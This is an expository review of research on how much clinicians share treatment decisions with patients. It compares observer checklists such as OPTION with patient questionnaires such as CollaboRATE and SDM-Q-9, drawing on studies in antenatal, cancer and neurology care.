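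Shania's obstetrician told her they would probably book a date for her induction at around 38 weeks, asked how her last one had gone and said this one would probably be similar. Shania said "Yep" twice, and the obstetrician said they would see her in two weeks. Nobody mentioned an alternative. Both raters gave a single mark, for raising the matter at all, and the score was 2.

A score of 24 may understate how well the first obstetrician shared the decision. Elise's own priority shaped the recommendation, but OPTION-12 has no item for working a preference into the decision. OPTION-5 has one, which may be one reason its averages are higher. Still, both obstetricians started with a plan, and only one gave the woman much opportunity to respond to it.

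Some of the 26 consultations may have included little that called for a shared decision, and a low score matters little for a routine swab. It matters more for induction, which has real alternatives, including waiting. The four conversations about induction averaged about 10, the same as the whole sample. Each score is for the decision on which the clinician involved the woman most in that appointment.

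### Lung cancer screening

Screening for lung cancer is a better test, because official bodies in the United States say clinicians should share this decision. A low-dose CT scan can find a tumour early, but it can also raise a false alarm or find a cancer that would never have caused trouble. *Evaluating Shared Decision Making for Lung Cancer Screening* (Brenner, Malo and colleagues, 2018) reports that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a thorough discussion of benefits and harms before screening starts. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for the scan only after a visit for shared decision-making in which the clinician uses a decision aid.

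Brenner and colleagues examined transcripts of 14 conversations in which a physician raised screening with a patient who seemed eligible. Half of the physicians worked in primary care and half were lung specialists. The average OPTION-12 score was 6, and the highest was 17. I.M. Matters (2018), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reported that all the physicians recommended the scan and that harms hardly came up. The visits lasted about 13 minutes on average, according to NEJM Journal Watch. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that 59 seconds were spent on screening and that no physician used a decision aid, although half of the patients had Medicare.

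It is hard to excuse these conversations by saying there was nothing to decide. However, there were only fourteen of them, recorded between April 2014 and March 2018. Medicare introduced its rule in February 2015, so some of the physicians may not have been required to use a decision aid at the time. A few may also have planned a longer talk at a later visit. Even so, a patient who hears a one-minute recommendation and nothing about false alarms has very little information on which to base a decision.

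### How often, as opposed to how much

These averages don't measure how often shared decision-making happens. If 100 consultations have an average score of 25, it could be that 25 of them scored a perfect 100 and the rest scored 0, so a quarter of the patients shared fully in the decision. The average would be the same if every consultation scored 25, but then no patient would have shared fully.

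An average score of 25 limits how many consultations can have scored high. Scores can't be negative, so at most half can have reached 50 and at most a third can have reached 75. Anything more precise requires the individual scores and a threshold above which a consultation counts as shared.

There is no agreed threshold for OPTION-12 scores, and the largest review found only two studies that proposed one. Hawke and colleagues treat scores below 35 as a low level of shared decision-making. They attribute this figure to later research with the instrument, because its developers described only marks of 0 or 1 on single items as low. None of the 26 Melbourne consultations or the lung cancer conversations reached 35, and the highest score in the video study by Mongilardi and colleagues was 31.3.

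No consultation in the three small studies scored above 35, which suggests that such scores are uncommon in these settings but does not rule them out. Even if one in ten consultations in the Melbourne clinics reached 35, a sample of 26 would contain none about 6% of the time. A score of 35 is also a modest standard, well below the 50 that a clinician would get for showing baseline skill on every item.

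One can also count how many consultations reach the developers' baseline mark of 2 on each behaviour. CURE's *Doctor-Patient Discussions on Harms of Lung Cancer Screening Virtually Nonexistent* reported that, for eight of the twelve behaviours, none of the 14 lung cancer conversations reached that mark.

The most direct attempt to measure a frequency is older than OPTION. In *Informed decision making in outpatient practice*, Braddock, Edwards and colleagues (1999) analysed 1993 recordings of 1,057 visits to American primary care physicians and surgeons. They identified 3,552 decisions and judged whether the discussion of each was complete, using criteria they chose themselves. The criteria were more demanding when more was at stake. For a basic decision, such as a laboratory test, the physician had to explain what the decision was about and ask for the patient's preference. The physician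 had to cover more for a new medication, and more still for a procedure such as an operation.

By this standard, 9% of the decisions were complete. The figure was 17% for basic decisions, but no intermediate decisions and only one complex decision passed. This is discouraging because patients have the most to gain from a discussion when the stakes are high. But some of the drop comes from the scoring, because a physician who missed only one topic got the same failing result as one who covered none.

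The share of decisions counted as informed depends heavily on whether a researcher requires only an explanation or a check of the patient's understanding. In the same recordings, physicians explained the nature of the intervention in 71% of decisions and checked the patient's understanding in 1.5%.

The measured rate of shared decision-making also depends on which decisions researchers count. *Evaluating Shared Decision-Making Across Clinical Topics in Primary Care* (Dillon, Stults and colleagues, 2016) scored every topic that needed a decision in 40 visits to Californian clinics. There were 200 topics, an average of five per visit, and one visit had 13. The average OPTION-5 score was 27.2, and scores ranged from 2.5 to 75. If a doctor shares one of five decisions in a visit, a researcher who scores only the best decision records a success, while one who counts every decision records a rate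 of 20%.

The average score was 27.2, with a standard deviation of about 15, so at most 31% of the topics can have reached 50, whatever the shape of the distribution. The true share was probably smaller. A clear majority of decisions in these clinics therefore did not get a decent discussion, though some did.

### Whether scores have risen

Scores have not clearly risen over time, although health services have promoted shared decision-making for decades. In the largest review, OPTION-12 studies from before the work of Couët and colleagues averaged 22.8 and later ones 25.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated trend was a rise of 0.28 points per year (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.90). Over ten years, that interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 9. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a smaller change remains possible.

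In OPTION-5 studies, by contrast, average scores fell by about 2 points per publication year, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. It seems unlikely that clinicians got worse so fast. A more plausible explanation is that researchers used the newer instrument in different clinics as it spread.

Ubbink and colleagues found no significant trend among general practitioners. The average score was 21.7 in studies published before 2012 and 18.7 in those from 2013 onwards.

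These comparisons are all limited because the groups of studies differ in country, illness and the kind of decision. Many of the studies also appeared years after the consultations took place. It is better to compare the same kind of consultation at two dates, as *Shared decision-making in general practice* (Meijers and colleagues, 2019) did with recordings from 2007 and 2015. According to Ubbink and colleagues, OPTION scores were significantly higher in 2015. Some places may therefore have made real progress that doesn't show in the reviews, but even the recent averages are low.

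### Setting and length

Specialists tend to score higher than family doctors. In the largest review, the averages were 27.3 in secondary care and 20.7 in primary care on OPTION-12, and 34.0 and 20.3 on OPTION-5. The reviewers suggest that specialists more often face decisions with obvious trade-offs, while family doctors have to fit several problems into a short visit. If so, part of the gap comes from the decisions each group faces, and specialists may not be better at involving patients.

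Finer comparisons, such as those between medical conditions, are much less reliable. Consultations about respiratory conditions had one of the lowest averages on OPTION-12 (20.4) and the highest on OPTION-5 (65.6). The two instruments overlap too much for the consultations themselves to explain this difference. Each category probably contains only a few studies, so one or two unusual clinics can strongly affect the average.

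Mongilardi and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between individual physicians' scores. The gap between their averages for private practice (16.5) and public practice (12.3) could be due to chance. In the Californian visits, scores were about 7 points lower for patients with less education. *Patient Characteristics and the Extent to Which Clinicians Involve Patients in Decision Making* (Keij and colleagues, 2024) pooled data on 1,614 patients and found no association between most social and demographic characteristics and how much clinicians involved patients.

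Studies with longer average consultations had higher scores. Each additional minute was associated with 0.32 more points on OPTION-12 and 0.54 more on OPTION-5, or about 3 and 5 points for ten minutes. Specialists also tend to have more time, so the effects of setting and length are hard to separate. When the reviewers entered both into the same model, specialist care was still associated with almost 10 more points on OPTION-12, while length made no clear difference. On OPTION-5, length still mattered and setting no longer had a clear effect.

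The other reviews don't settle this. Couët and colleagues found that longer consultations had higher scores in 8 of the 15 studies that examined length. Ubbink and colleagues found no effect of length. That would fit the idea that setting matters rather than length, since all their doctors worked in general practice. But their median consultation lasted under 11 minutes, so they had little chance to see the effect of a half-hour consultation. The OPTION-5 model is based on only 18 studies.

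Across the 26 antenatal consultations, length and score are only loosely connected, with a correlation of about 0.4. Elise's appointment lasted 31 minutes and Shania's lasted 8. Yet the second-highest score, 20, came from a consultation of less than 14 minutes, and the longest, at almost 45 minutes, scored 15.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that more time produces more sharing. Involving the patient may itself lengthen the consultation, because going through the options takes time. A long appointment may also include a physical examination and several other topics, with no more talk about the decision than a short one.

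### Volunteers who know they are being recorded

Researchers can only record people who agree to it. Clinicians who think they communicate badly are probably less likely to agree, and those who do take part may try harder than usual because they are being recorded (the Hawthorne effect). Both would make the published scores higher than those of ordinary practice.

Hawke and colleagues tried to reduce the second problem. They recorded sound instead of video, gave the recorder to the woman and stayed in the waiting room. They also told participants that the study was about communication with women of different body sizes, without mentioning shared decision-making. A clinician who wanted to make a good impression might then have been especially polite, but would have had no particular reason to list the options. These steps don't address the first problem, because the researchers chose participants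 partly for their willingness to take part.

These effects are hard to estimate in points, because the obvious comparison would require scores for consultations that nobody recorded. They are probably larger when clinicians know what the raters are looking for. The pooled averages in the largest review include the control groups of trials, whose clinicians had often agreed to join a study about involving patients. If that made them more careful, the averages of 25.1 and 31.8 are too high as estimates for unrecorded consultations.

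## How recommendations and agreement work in recorded talk

Some researchers use conversation analysis, the detailed study of how people get things done by talking, to learn how a patient comes to say yes to a treatment, which a low OPTION score can't explain. They transcribe a recording in detail, including overlaps, half-finished words and pauses of a fifth of a second. Then they work out what the speaker is doing with each remark, such as recommending, offering or resisting, and how the other person responds.

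Toerien, Reuber and colleagues (2018), in *Generating the perception of choice*, used this method on 223 consultations they recorded in neurology clinics in Glasgow and Sheffield. Afterwards, the researchers asked the neurologists whether they had given the patient a choice about treatment or further management, and asked the patients much the same question.

### Recommending one option or listing several

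The neurologists reached decisions in three main ways. They recommended something ("you should try x"), listed options ("you could try x or you could try y") or asked for the patient's view ("how do you feel about trying x?"). After a recommendation, the patient only has to accept. With a full list of options, the neurologist indicates that there is a decision to make, names the options and then asks what the patient thinks of them, so "okay" is not an adequate answer.

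A young man with epilepsy needed a replacement for a drug that wasn't working well. His neurologist explained the advantages and disadvantages of three alternatives and asked whether he had any thoughts. The man wasn't keen on the second drug, which could affect his vision and weight. The third interested him, but he was wary because it was new and the neurologist had little experience with it. "So really it's the first one," he concluded. The neurologist had clearly steered him, and even joked that he hadn't done a great job of selling the second drug, but the man considered each option and gave his own reasons.

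The same neurologist offered another young man with epilepsy a choice of two drugs and asked if either appealed to him. The man said nothing for more than a second and then seemed to laugh. His mother asked about weight loss, and his father asked for the neurologist's professional opinion. The neurologist recommended one of the drugs and the family accepted it, so the patient didn't make the choice he had been offered.

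Toerien and colleagues had answers from both the patient and the neurologist for 196 consultations, and in 105 of them (54%) both said that there had been a choice. They agreed on this in 18 of the 19 consultations (95%) in which the neurologist listed options and, by subtraction, in 87 of the other 177 (49%). The wording may not be the whole cause of the difference, because neurologists probably list options more often when there are several good ones.

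### Lists that lead to one answer

Doctors can also list options as a way of getting a recommendation accepted. One man had no symptoms, but a scan had unexpectedly shown an abnormality. The neurologist said they could either do nothing or look for possible causes, then recommended looking for causes without asking what the man thought. While the neurologist explained the blood tests and the lumbar puncture (taking fluid from the spine with a needle), the man said "mhm", "yeah" and "okay". His first full question was how long the tests would take.

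Another neurologist's patient had unexplained "turns", and he recommended a monitor that she could wear at home. She didn't reply and went on showing him her diary of the turns. Patients can resist a recommendation by withholding agreement rather than saying no, but this woman had a mild learning difficulty and may just have been following her own line of thought. The neurologist asked what she thought and explained his reasons again. When she still didn't agree, he told her she needed to decide whether to keep trying to record the turns, and then maybe treat them, or to "soldier on". Her mother rejected soldiering on, and both women agreed to the recordings.

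In both of these consultations, patient and neurologist reported afterwards that there had been a choice. The two reports differed in only one consultation with a list, where the neurologist reported giving a choice but the patient, a woman whose epilepsy was not fully under control, reported not having one. He had told her that she could try other drugs, that each had perhaps a couple of percent chance of helping, and that it was her choice. She replied that she just needed to stick with the situation she had. Toerien and colleagues think the reports differed because none of her options seemed likely to help.

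They warn that listing options can hide a clinician's authority as well as reduce it. They compare some lists to a parent asking a child whether she would like to tidy up or go to bed. So a patient's report that there was a choice is weak evidence that the clinician left the decision open.

Silence gives patients some influence, since a clinician who wants agreement has to explain more, ask again or offer something else. But *Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health‐care encounters* (Land, Parry and Seymour, 2017), a review of conversation analyses of English-language consultations, concluded that patients have few opportunities to affect decisions, and that the way clinicians talk can increase or reduce those opportunities.

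Clinicians may also steer patients without meaning to. *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Dutch Breast Cancer Surveillance Decision Aid* describes consultations about check-ups after breast cancer in which clinicians nearly always stressed that the woman's preferences would guide the decision. Some then told her what they would normally advise and added that she could choose something else, but doing so would mean going against their advice.

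A patient can be aware of all this and content with it. In *Patients’ views on the use of an Option Grid for knee osteoarthritis*, a 67-year-old woman said her clinician "helped me to make me mind up that he was right". Her words are close to a definition of endorsement, though she added that her circumstances had also influenced her.

### Recommendations and preferences in prostate cancer

Close reading of a conversation can show how a clinician gets agreement, but not whether the patient had wanted something else. Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017), in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, come closest to testing whether he had in real consultations. They knew what each man had said he wanted beforehand, what his urologist recommended in the recorded consultation and, for most of the men, which treatment he later received.

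The study followed 257 men with early prostate cancer at four American hospitals for military veterans. They saw 47 urologists, most still in training. One option was active treatment with surgery or radiotherapy, which can cause erectile and urinary problems. The other was active surveillance, in which the man has regular tests and lives with an untreated cancer for the time being. All the men had received a decision aid. Before the appointment, when the men did not yet know whether they had cancer, the researchers asked them which treatments they thought they might have if they did. Coders later rated how strongly the urologist had recommended each option.

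The researchers could analyse the treatment of 211 men. When the urologist recommended active treatment, 97 of 118 men (82%) had it. When the urologist recommended surveillance, only 2 of 37 (5%) had active treatment. The published totals imply that 14 of the 56 men whose urologist was neutral (25%) had active treatment.

The men's initial preferences had no detectable relationship with the care they received. Before the appointment, 104 of the 211 leaned towards active treatment, 32 leaned towards surveillance, and 75 had no clear preference. With only 32 men in one group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points, but that is much smaller than the 77-point gap between the two recommendations.

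Preferences didn't noticeably shape the recommendations either. The urologists based them mostly on the man's age and his Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. They recommended surveillance to 2 of the 41 men who had initially preferred it. Urologists asked about sexual function or activity in 67% of the appointments, but asked how important sex was to the man in only 12%. Most of them had explained all the treatments thoroughly, so the main thing missing was discussion of what mattered to the patient in choosing between them.

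Most of these men may have only endorsed a recommendation, but they may also have had their own reasons to agree with it. Their initial preferences were answers to a hypothetical question, and a man who learns that he has a more aggressive tumour has a good reason to change his mind. Age and Gleason score may have influenced both his choice and the urologist's recommendation. Nobody randomised the recommendations, so a man who carefully weighed the same medical facts and reached the same conclusion would look just like one who deferred.

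Some men clearly did decide for themselves. One younger man chose surveillance because he could "not afford to miss work right now", although his urologist had recommended against it. Of the 118 men whose urologist recommended active treatment, 21 were on surveillance according to their records, though a few may have had treatment elsewhere.

Still, a recommendation can hardly reflect what a man cares about if nobody has asked him. For most of these men, the results look more like endorsement of a recommendation than a shared decision.

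Later research points in a similar direction, with one partial exception. According to Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions*, another research group sorted patients into three types by their preferences. The physician's recommendation predicted active treatment, but the patient's type didn't. These patients were very satisfied and felt little conflict about the decision. Their physicians may have taken their preferences into account in ways the researchers didn't measure, or the patients may have been happy to follow advice.

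*Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions* reports a more encouraging result. Of 224 men, 61% had a treatment that matched how much the possible side effects had influenced them. But with only two broad options, many men would get a matching treatment by chance.

### Whether patients know there is a choice

In *Fostering Choice Awareness for Shared Decision Making*, Kunneman, Branda and colleagues (2018) looked for moments in video recordings when clinicians made patients aware of a choice. They found such moments in 53% of consultations, according to *Problem‐based shared decision making* (Montori, Ruissen and colleagues, 2022). The recordings came from trials of tools that help clinicians share decisions, so the figure for ordinary practice is probably lower.

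It was much lower in another study by Kunneman's group, of 100 consultations about additional treatment before or after cancer surgery. In 3 of them, the clinicians said the purpose of the visit was to make a treatment decision, and in 44 they said it was to explain the details of treatment. Nobody explicitly presented going without the treatment as an option. *Empowering patients in decision‐making in radiation oncology*, which discusses the study, points out that this also calls the patients' informed consent into question. The treatments were radiotherapy for rectal cancer and chemotherapy for breast cancer, and both have harms that might reasonably lead some people to refuse them.

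Clinicians may not notice the omission because the need for a decision is obvious to them. In *‘So Let's Go On Like This?’*, a study of multiple sclerosis care, a neurologist said it seemed very logical that a decision was due, but wasn't sure patients found it as logical.

Telling patients that they have a choice may not change much. In *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2022) showed videos of a consultation to 684 people, who imagined being the patient. Viewers rated how much room they felt they had to be involved at 5.2 on average when the physician drew attention to the choice, and 5.0 when the physician did not. But the physician presented two treatments in every version, so all the viewers could tell there was more than one. The effect might be larger when the physician would otherwise not mention the alternative.

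### Would fairer scoring raise the scores?

Critics of checklists have several objections to observers' low scores. Some of their corrections would raise the scores, but probably not enough to make them high.

The best reason to think the true scores are higher is that some decisions take several visits, and a single recording can miss the visit in which the clinician went through the options. When a patient sees the same clinician each time, OPTION-5 takes the best mark on each item across visits, so the combined score is at least as high as that of the best single visit. When patients see different members of a team, however, Elwyn and colleagues recommend averaging the visits. A surgeon who leaves the explaining to a nurse could then lower the team's score, even if the patient ended up well informed. It is hard to say how much single recordings understate scores without recordings of every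 visit.

Leaving out decisions with only one sensible option should also raise an average, provided those decisions score low. But including such decisions can't explain all the low scores. Gionfriddo and colleagues scored only decisions for which at least two alternatives were available or mentioned, and their averages were still around 20. It also can't explain the very low scores for lung cancer screening.

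Another complaint is that OPTION scores only the clinician. One woman in the multiple sclerosis study had some trouble urinating. Her clinician mentioned medication and physiotherapy and asked whether the problem needed looking into or was okay for now. She said to leave it because she already took two pills for it and was under a lot of stress. The researchers used this as an example of a clinician not making the patient aware of a choice, but she gave a good reason and largely made the decision herself.

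Measuring the patient's contribution would make some consultations look more shared without raising the clinician's score, but it would add little where the patient says only "mhm" and "okay".

Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, surveyed 7,169 patients and found that only 5.5% preferred a passive role, while 62.2% wanted to collaborate and 32.4% wanted an active role. In the study of side effects and prostate cancer treatment, 2.7% wanted the physician to make the final decision. Many clinicians nevertheless believe that patients would rather leave the decision to them.

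In *Is There a Relationship between Shared Decision Making and Breast Cancer Patients’ Trust...*, a study of 101 patients, the share who wanted the oncologist to decide was larger, at 21%. Consultations in that study averaged 15.5 on OPTION-12. Even if the consultations with those 21% had all scored 0, the others would have averaged only about 20, so patients' wishes can't account for the low scores. Patients' preferences about who decides are also separate from their preferences about treatment, and a clinician who decides for a patient still needs to know what she cares about.

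Montori and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that comparing options is only one of four forms of shared decision-making, and that the right form depends on the patient's problem. The others are negotiating a conflict, solving a practical problem and coming to terms with what an illness means for one's life. For example, a man who keeps missing his insulin because he works nights may need to plan a routine with his doctor more than he needs to compare drugs.

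Montori and colleagues looked for four forms of shared decision-making in 100 recorded visits for type 2 diabetes, 69 of them from the arm of a trial that gave clinicians a conversation aid. At least one form appeared in 86 visits, and comparing treatments made up only a third of the instances. The standard steps (making the patient aware of a choice, informing them, discussing preferences and deciding) appeared in that order in at most 16 visits. The researchers conclude that measures based on these steps miss much of the sharing that takes place.

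The finding about order doesn't affect OPTION, because raters can score the items in any order. The figure of 86 is less impressive than it sounds, because a single instance was enough for a visit to count. The coding scheme was new, and the researcher who proposed the four forms was on the team, so other researchers need to test the scheme.

On OPTION-12, the same visits averaged 26.4 when clinician and patient compared treatments and 20.5 when they used only the other forms. If the checklist's bias towards comparing treatments explained the whole gap, correcting for it would add about 6 points to the second group's average. Accepting the broader definition would greatly increase the number of consultations that count as shared, but scores would still be low, even for the visits the checklist fits best.

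Some corrections would lower the scores. In the 14 diabetes visits with none of the four forms, the coders still found an average of 2.7 standard steps per visit, so a clinician can complete some of the steps without any real collaboration. The neurologist who offered monitoring or soldiering on told his patient there was a decision to make, named two options and asked which she wanted. OPTION-5 would give him marks for that whether or not he presented the options fairly, because none of its items covers fairness of presentation.

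## What patients report afterwards

Observers give most recorded consultations low scores for shared decision-making, but patients who fill in a questionnaire afterwards usually report a lot of it. How much they report depends on the question. Patients tend to give high ratings for the clinician's effort, and lower ones when asked whether particular things happened, such as a discussion of reasons against the treatment.

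### Three questions about effort

CollaboRATE is a patient-reported measure that Elwyn, the lead developer of OPTION, created with colleagues and patients. Patients rate how much effort went into helping them understand their health issues, listening to what matters most to them about those issues, and including what matters most to them in choosing what to do next. Each rating runs from 0 (no effort) to 9 (every effort).

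In *The Psychometric Properties of CollaboRATE*, Barr, Thompson and colleagues (2014) explain that they wanted a very short questionnaire because scoring recordings takes too much work for routine care, and four of the five patient questionnaires they found had at least five items, which they considered a burden on patients. All five also referred to a "decision", although patients don't always realise that anyone has made one. CollaboRATE avoids the word, so a patient can answer the questions after any visit. But she can also give full marks to a visit in which the clinician never mentioned a choice.

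Researchers turn the answers into a score in two ways. For the mean score, they add up each patient's three answers, multiply the sum by 3.704 so that the maximum of 27 becomes 100, and average the results. Some studies leave the mean on the 0 to 9 scale. The top score is the percentage of patients who answer 9 to all three questions. The developers' guide, *Scoring collaboRATE*, strongly recommends the top score as easier to interpret and better at detecting differences between clinicians and clinics.

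The mean score and the top score can rank clinics differently. Suppose ten patients rate each of two clinics. At the first, two patients answer 9 to everything and the other eight answer 9, 9 and 8, so the mean score is 97 out of 100 but the top score is only 20%. At the second, five patients answer 9 to everything and five answer 4 to everything, so the mean score is 72 and the top score is 50%. The second clinic has the higher top score because only patients who answer 9 to everything count towards it, so an 8 is scored the same as a 0.

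Real results can look much like the first clinic's. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, a 2026 study of kidney transplant care, the mean score before the intervention was 7.83 out of 9, or 87 out of 100, and 28.1% of patients gave the top score.

### What a score of 46 means

Barr and colleagues tested CollaboRATE on an online sample of American adults. They made six animations of a consultation between a woman with a slipped disc and her doctor, varying whether the doctor explained the problem thoroughly, asked about her preferences and used those preferences in the decision. Each participant watched one animation, imagined being the patient and filled in the questionnaires. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants for answering too quickly, which left 1,341.

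| Elements of sharing in the consultation | Viewers | CollaboRATE mean | CollaboRATE top score | SDM-Q-9 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 46.0 | 4.9% | 37.1 |
| One | 443 | 69.6 | 17.9% | 63.2 |
| Two | 425 | 82.0 | 31.1% | 75.1 |
| All three | 203 | 85.8 | 39.9% | 82.0 |

The scores rise in the right order, so viewers could tell the consultations apart. But a consultation with no sharing still got almost half the maximum score, only 40 points less than one with all three elements. Observers' scores start much lower because a rater who hears no attempt at a behaviour gives it 0. An average of 70 from patients and 25 from observers may therefore reflect much the same standard of care. In this experiment, a consultation with one of the three elements typically scored 70. The viewers weren't real patients, though, so the table can't be used to convert a clinic's score.

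The differences are also smallest at the upper end. Adding the third element raised the mean by less than 4 points, so a good clinic would have trouble showing further improvement. Some of the rise may be due to longer consultations rather than sharing, because the consultation with none of the elements lasted about two minutes and the one with all three lasted almost nine.

The experiment's results don't support the claim in *Scoring collaboRATE* that the top score is the proportion of patients who had "gold standard" shared decision making. In the experiment, 60% of viewers gave less than full marks to a consultation that contained everything the researchers were looking for, and about 5% gave full marks to one that contained none of it.

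The answers to the third question suggest a halo effect. In the consultations with only one element, the doctor never used the woman's preferences in the decision. Yet 22% of the people who watched these consultations gave him full marks for including what mattered most to her, compared with 9% of those who saw no sharing. Viewers seem to have given him credit for this because he had explained things well or asked about her preferences.

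A good impression from one consultation may also raise ratings of a later one. Thirty-three people watched the consultation with all three elements and then, a week or two later, the one with none. They gave the one with none an average of 66, while people who watched it first gave it an average of 46. The group was small, but the same could easily happen with a patient who has known and liked her doctor for years.

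Barr and colleagues had also hoped that CollaboRATE scores would be largely unrelated to ratings of the doctor's technical skill, but found a moderate correlation (0.42 for the mean score). They concluded that technical skill was a poor comparison, because scores on the other questionnaires were also related to it. It seems at least as likely that all of these questionnaires partly measure how good the doctor seems overall.

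### Nine statements about the decision

The SDM-Q-9 is longer and closer to OPTION. The patient rates nine statements about the steps of shared decision-making on a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". The first statement is that the doctor made clear that a decision was needed. Others cover the options, their advantages and disadvantages, and which one the patient prefers. The total runs from 0 to 100. SDM-Q-Doc is a matching version for the clinician.

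Ubbink, van Asbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the CollaboRATE and SDM-Q-9 questionnaires*, pooled five Dutch hospital studies in which 442 patients filled in both questionnaires. Patients reported a high level of shared decision-making on both, with median scores of 88.9 on CollaboRATE and 80.0 on the SDM-Q-9. CollaboRATE scores were systematically 12.5 points higher. Patients gave the highest possible score on 37.5% of the CollaboRATE questionnaires and 17% of the SDM-Q-9s, so both have a ceiling effect, which is stronger for CollaboRATE.

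The correlation between the two questionnaires was only 0.53, although both are supposed to measure the same thing in the same consultation. It was 0.79 in the experiment with animated consultations, which deliberately included very poor ones that are easy to tell from good ones on any questionnaire. When most patients score near the top of both scales, small differences in how they read a question can change how they rank. A hospital that switches from one questionnaire to the other can't compare its new scores with its old ones.

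Specific questionnaire statements can be hard to answer. In *Measuring shared decision-making in the pediatric outpatient setting*, Hurley, Bradley-Ewing and colleagues (2019) gave both questionnaires to about 1,000 parents of young children with coughs, colds and similar infections. The parents found CollaboRATE easier to understand and more relevant, because it was often unclear what "the decision" in such a visit was.

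CollaboRATE scores also correlated more strongly with parents' satisfaction with the visit (0.52) than SDM-Q-9 scores did (0.34). Hurley and colleagues count this in CollaboRATE's favour, but it is more a reason for caution when measuring whether parents took part in a decision, because a parent can be very satisfied with a kind doctor who decided everything.

### Asking patients to think first

Patients may give the top score of 9 without much thought. In *Reflecting on shared decision making*, Kunneman, LaVecchia and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the number of top scores by asking patients to reflect before they gave a number.

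In the first experiment, 107 people at a Mayo Clinic outpatient department returned a questionnaire, but only 43 remembered a recent appointment that included an important health decision. Of the 16 who got the ordinary CollaboRATE, 10 gave a top score, compared with 11 of the 27 who first had to name the efforts the clinician had made. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

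The second experiment was larger, with 212 patients at clinics in Florida. About half of them first wrote down what had gone well in the conversation, what could have gone better, whether the clinician understood their situation, what the plan was and why it made sense. The top score was 82% in this group and 81% in the group that went straight to CollaboRATE. (These percentages seem to leave out incomplete questionnaires. Counting everyone, they would be 75% and 80%, which is also within chance.)

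The patients' written answers are more informative than their scores. About a third said only that everything had gone well, or left the question blank. Others praised the clinician as caring, attentive or knowledgeable. There were four complaints, including two about time and one from a patient who wished there was a magic pill. Few of the answers were about comparing options.

Kunneman and colleagues couldn't rule out that these patients' consultations had been excellent, because nobody recorded them. But one patient, explaining why the plan made sense, wrote "I believe in my doctor's advice. I believe in him." That is a good reason to trust a recommendation, but a patient who only endorsed the recommendation could give the same reason.

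Patients may also have given higher scores because they handed in their forms before leaving the clinic. *Scoring collaboRATE* warns that scores vary little unless patients can count on confidentiality.

### Asking what happened

Researchers can survey patients about what happened in the consultation instead of asking for a rating. For example, they can ask whether the doctor said there was an alternative, whether the patient and doctor discussed reasons not to have the operation, and whether anyone asked what the patient wanted. Patients can still misremember, but their answers are less likely to depend on how much they liked the doctor.

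American researchers have asked national samples such questions for almost twenty years. *Deficits and variations in patients' experience with making 9 common medical decisions* reports a telephone survey from 2006 and 2007, in which 2,473 adults aged 40 or over described decisions from the previous two years. The share of decisions driven by the patient ranged from 16% for blood pressure treatment to 48% for knee or hip replacement.

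Fowler, Gerstein and Barry repeated the exercise in 2011 with ten decisions, including ones about common medications, tests and operations (*How Patient Centered Are Medical Decisions?*, 2013). Medical Xpress reported that patients often didn't describe a high level of shared decision-making (*How patient centered are medical decisions?*, 2013). In a commentary for physicians, Wilke saw the most room for improvement in discussions of cancer screening and common chronic diseases (*In Loco Parentis*, 2013).

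The high CollaboRATE scores from Dutch hospital patients contrast with the results of a Dutch national survey of people with current or past cancer (Kuijpers, van Veenendaal and colleagues, 2022, *Shared decision making in cancer treatment*). Only 44% said they had discussed their personal priorities when deciding on treatment, and 34% their plans for the future. About a quarter had wanted to talk about the long-term consequences of treatment but hadn't. These were different patients, and some were looking back over a longer time, so memory may explain part of the gap. Memory seems unlikely to explain most of it, because a conversation about one's plans during cancer treatment is hard to forget.

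Factual questions don't always produce low scores. The Shared Decision Making Process survey, from Massachusetts General Hospital, has four, each worth one point, about alternatives, reasons for the treatment, reasons against it and the patient's wishes. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet* for the survey gives results for 5,330 patients after joint or back surgery. The average scores out of 4 were 2.8 for knee replacement, 2.9 for hip replacement, and 3.1 and 3.3 for two kinds of back surgery.

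These hospitals had been trying to share decisions, which may account for much of the result. The scoring is also lenient, because reporting "some" discussion of the drawbacks earns the same point as reporting "a lot". And the survey covers only people who had the operation, so it could miss some of the best conversations, in which patients heard the drawbacks and decided against surgery.

Patients report some parts of a consultation more accurately than others. When researchers compared women's answers with recordings of their breast cancer consultations, the two matched fairly well on whether the doctor had presented options, but poorly on whether the doctor had asked what the woman wanted. This is a problem for measuring shared decision-making, because a doctor who explains the options without asking what the patient wants has not shared the decision.

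### Patients' answers as an official measure

Health services find short questionnaires appealing because they can use them to compare thousands of clinicians. *Translation and Psychometric Evaluation in Cancer Care of the German Version*, a 2025 study, describes the CollaboRATE questionnaire as suitable for large surveys and even for pay-for-performance schemes.

The National Quality Forum, a US organisation that evaluated health care quality measures, reviewed CollaboRATE. Its *Measure Worksheet* for CollaboRATE includes 31,265 responses from patients of 153 medical groups in California. The percentage of patients who gave the highest possible score averaged 60% across the groups and ranged from 36% to 75%.

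Some of that range is chance. Only about 1.2% of the variation in patients' answers lay between the groups, and the rest lay between patients of the same group. This share is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It determines how reliable a group's score is, meaning how much of the differences between groups' scores is real:

reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Here n is the number of patients who answered. With the average of 204 responses per group, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.71, which is acceptable for comparing groups. *Scoring collaboRATE* sets a minimum of 25 responses, which would give a reliability of only about 0.23. A medical group like those in California would need roughly 190 responses to reach 0.7.

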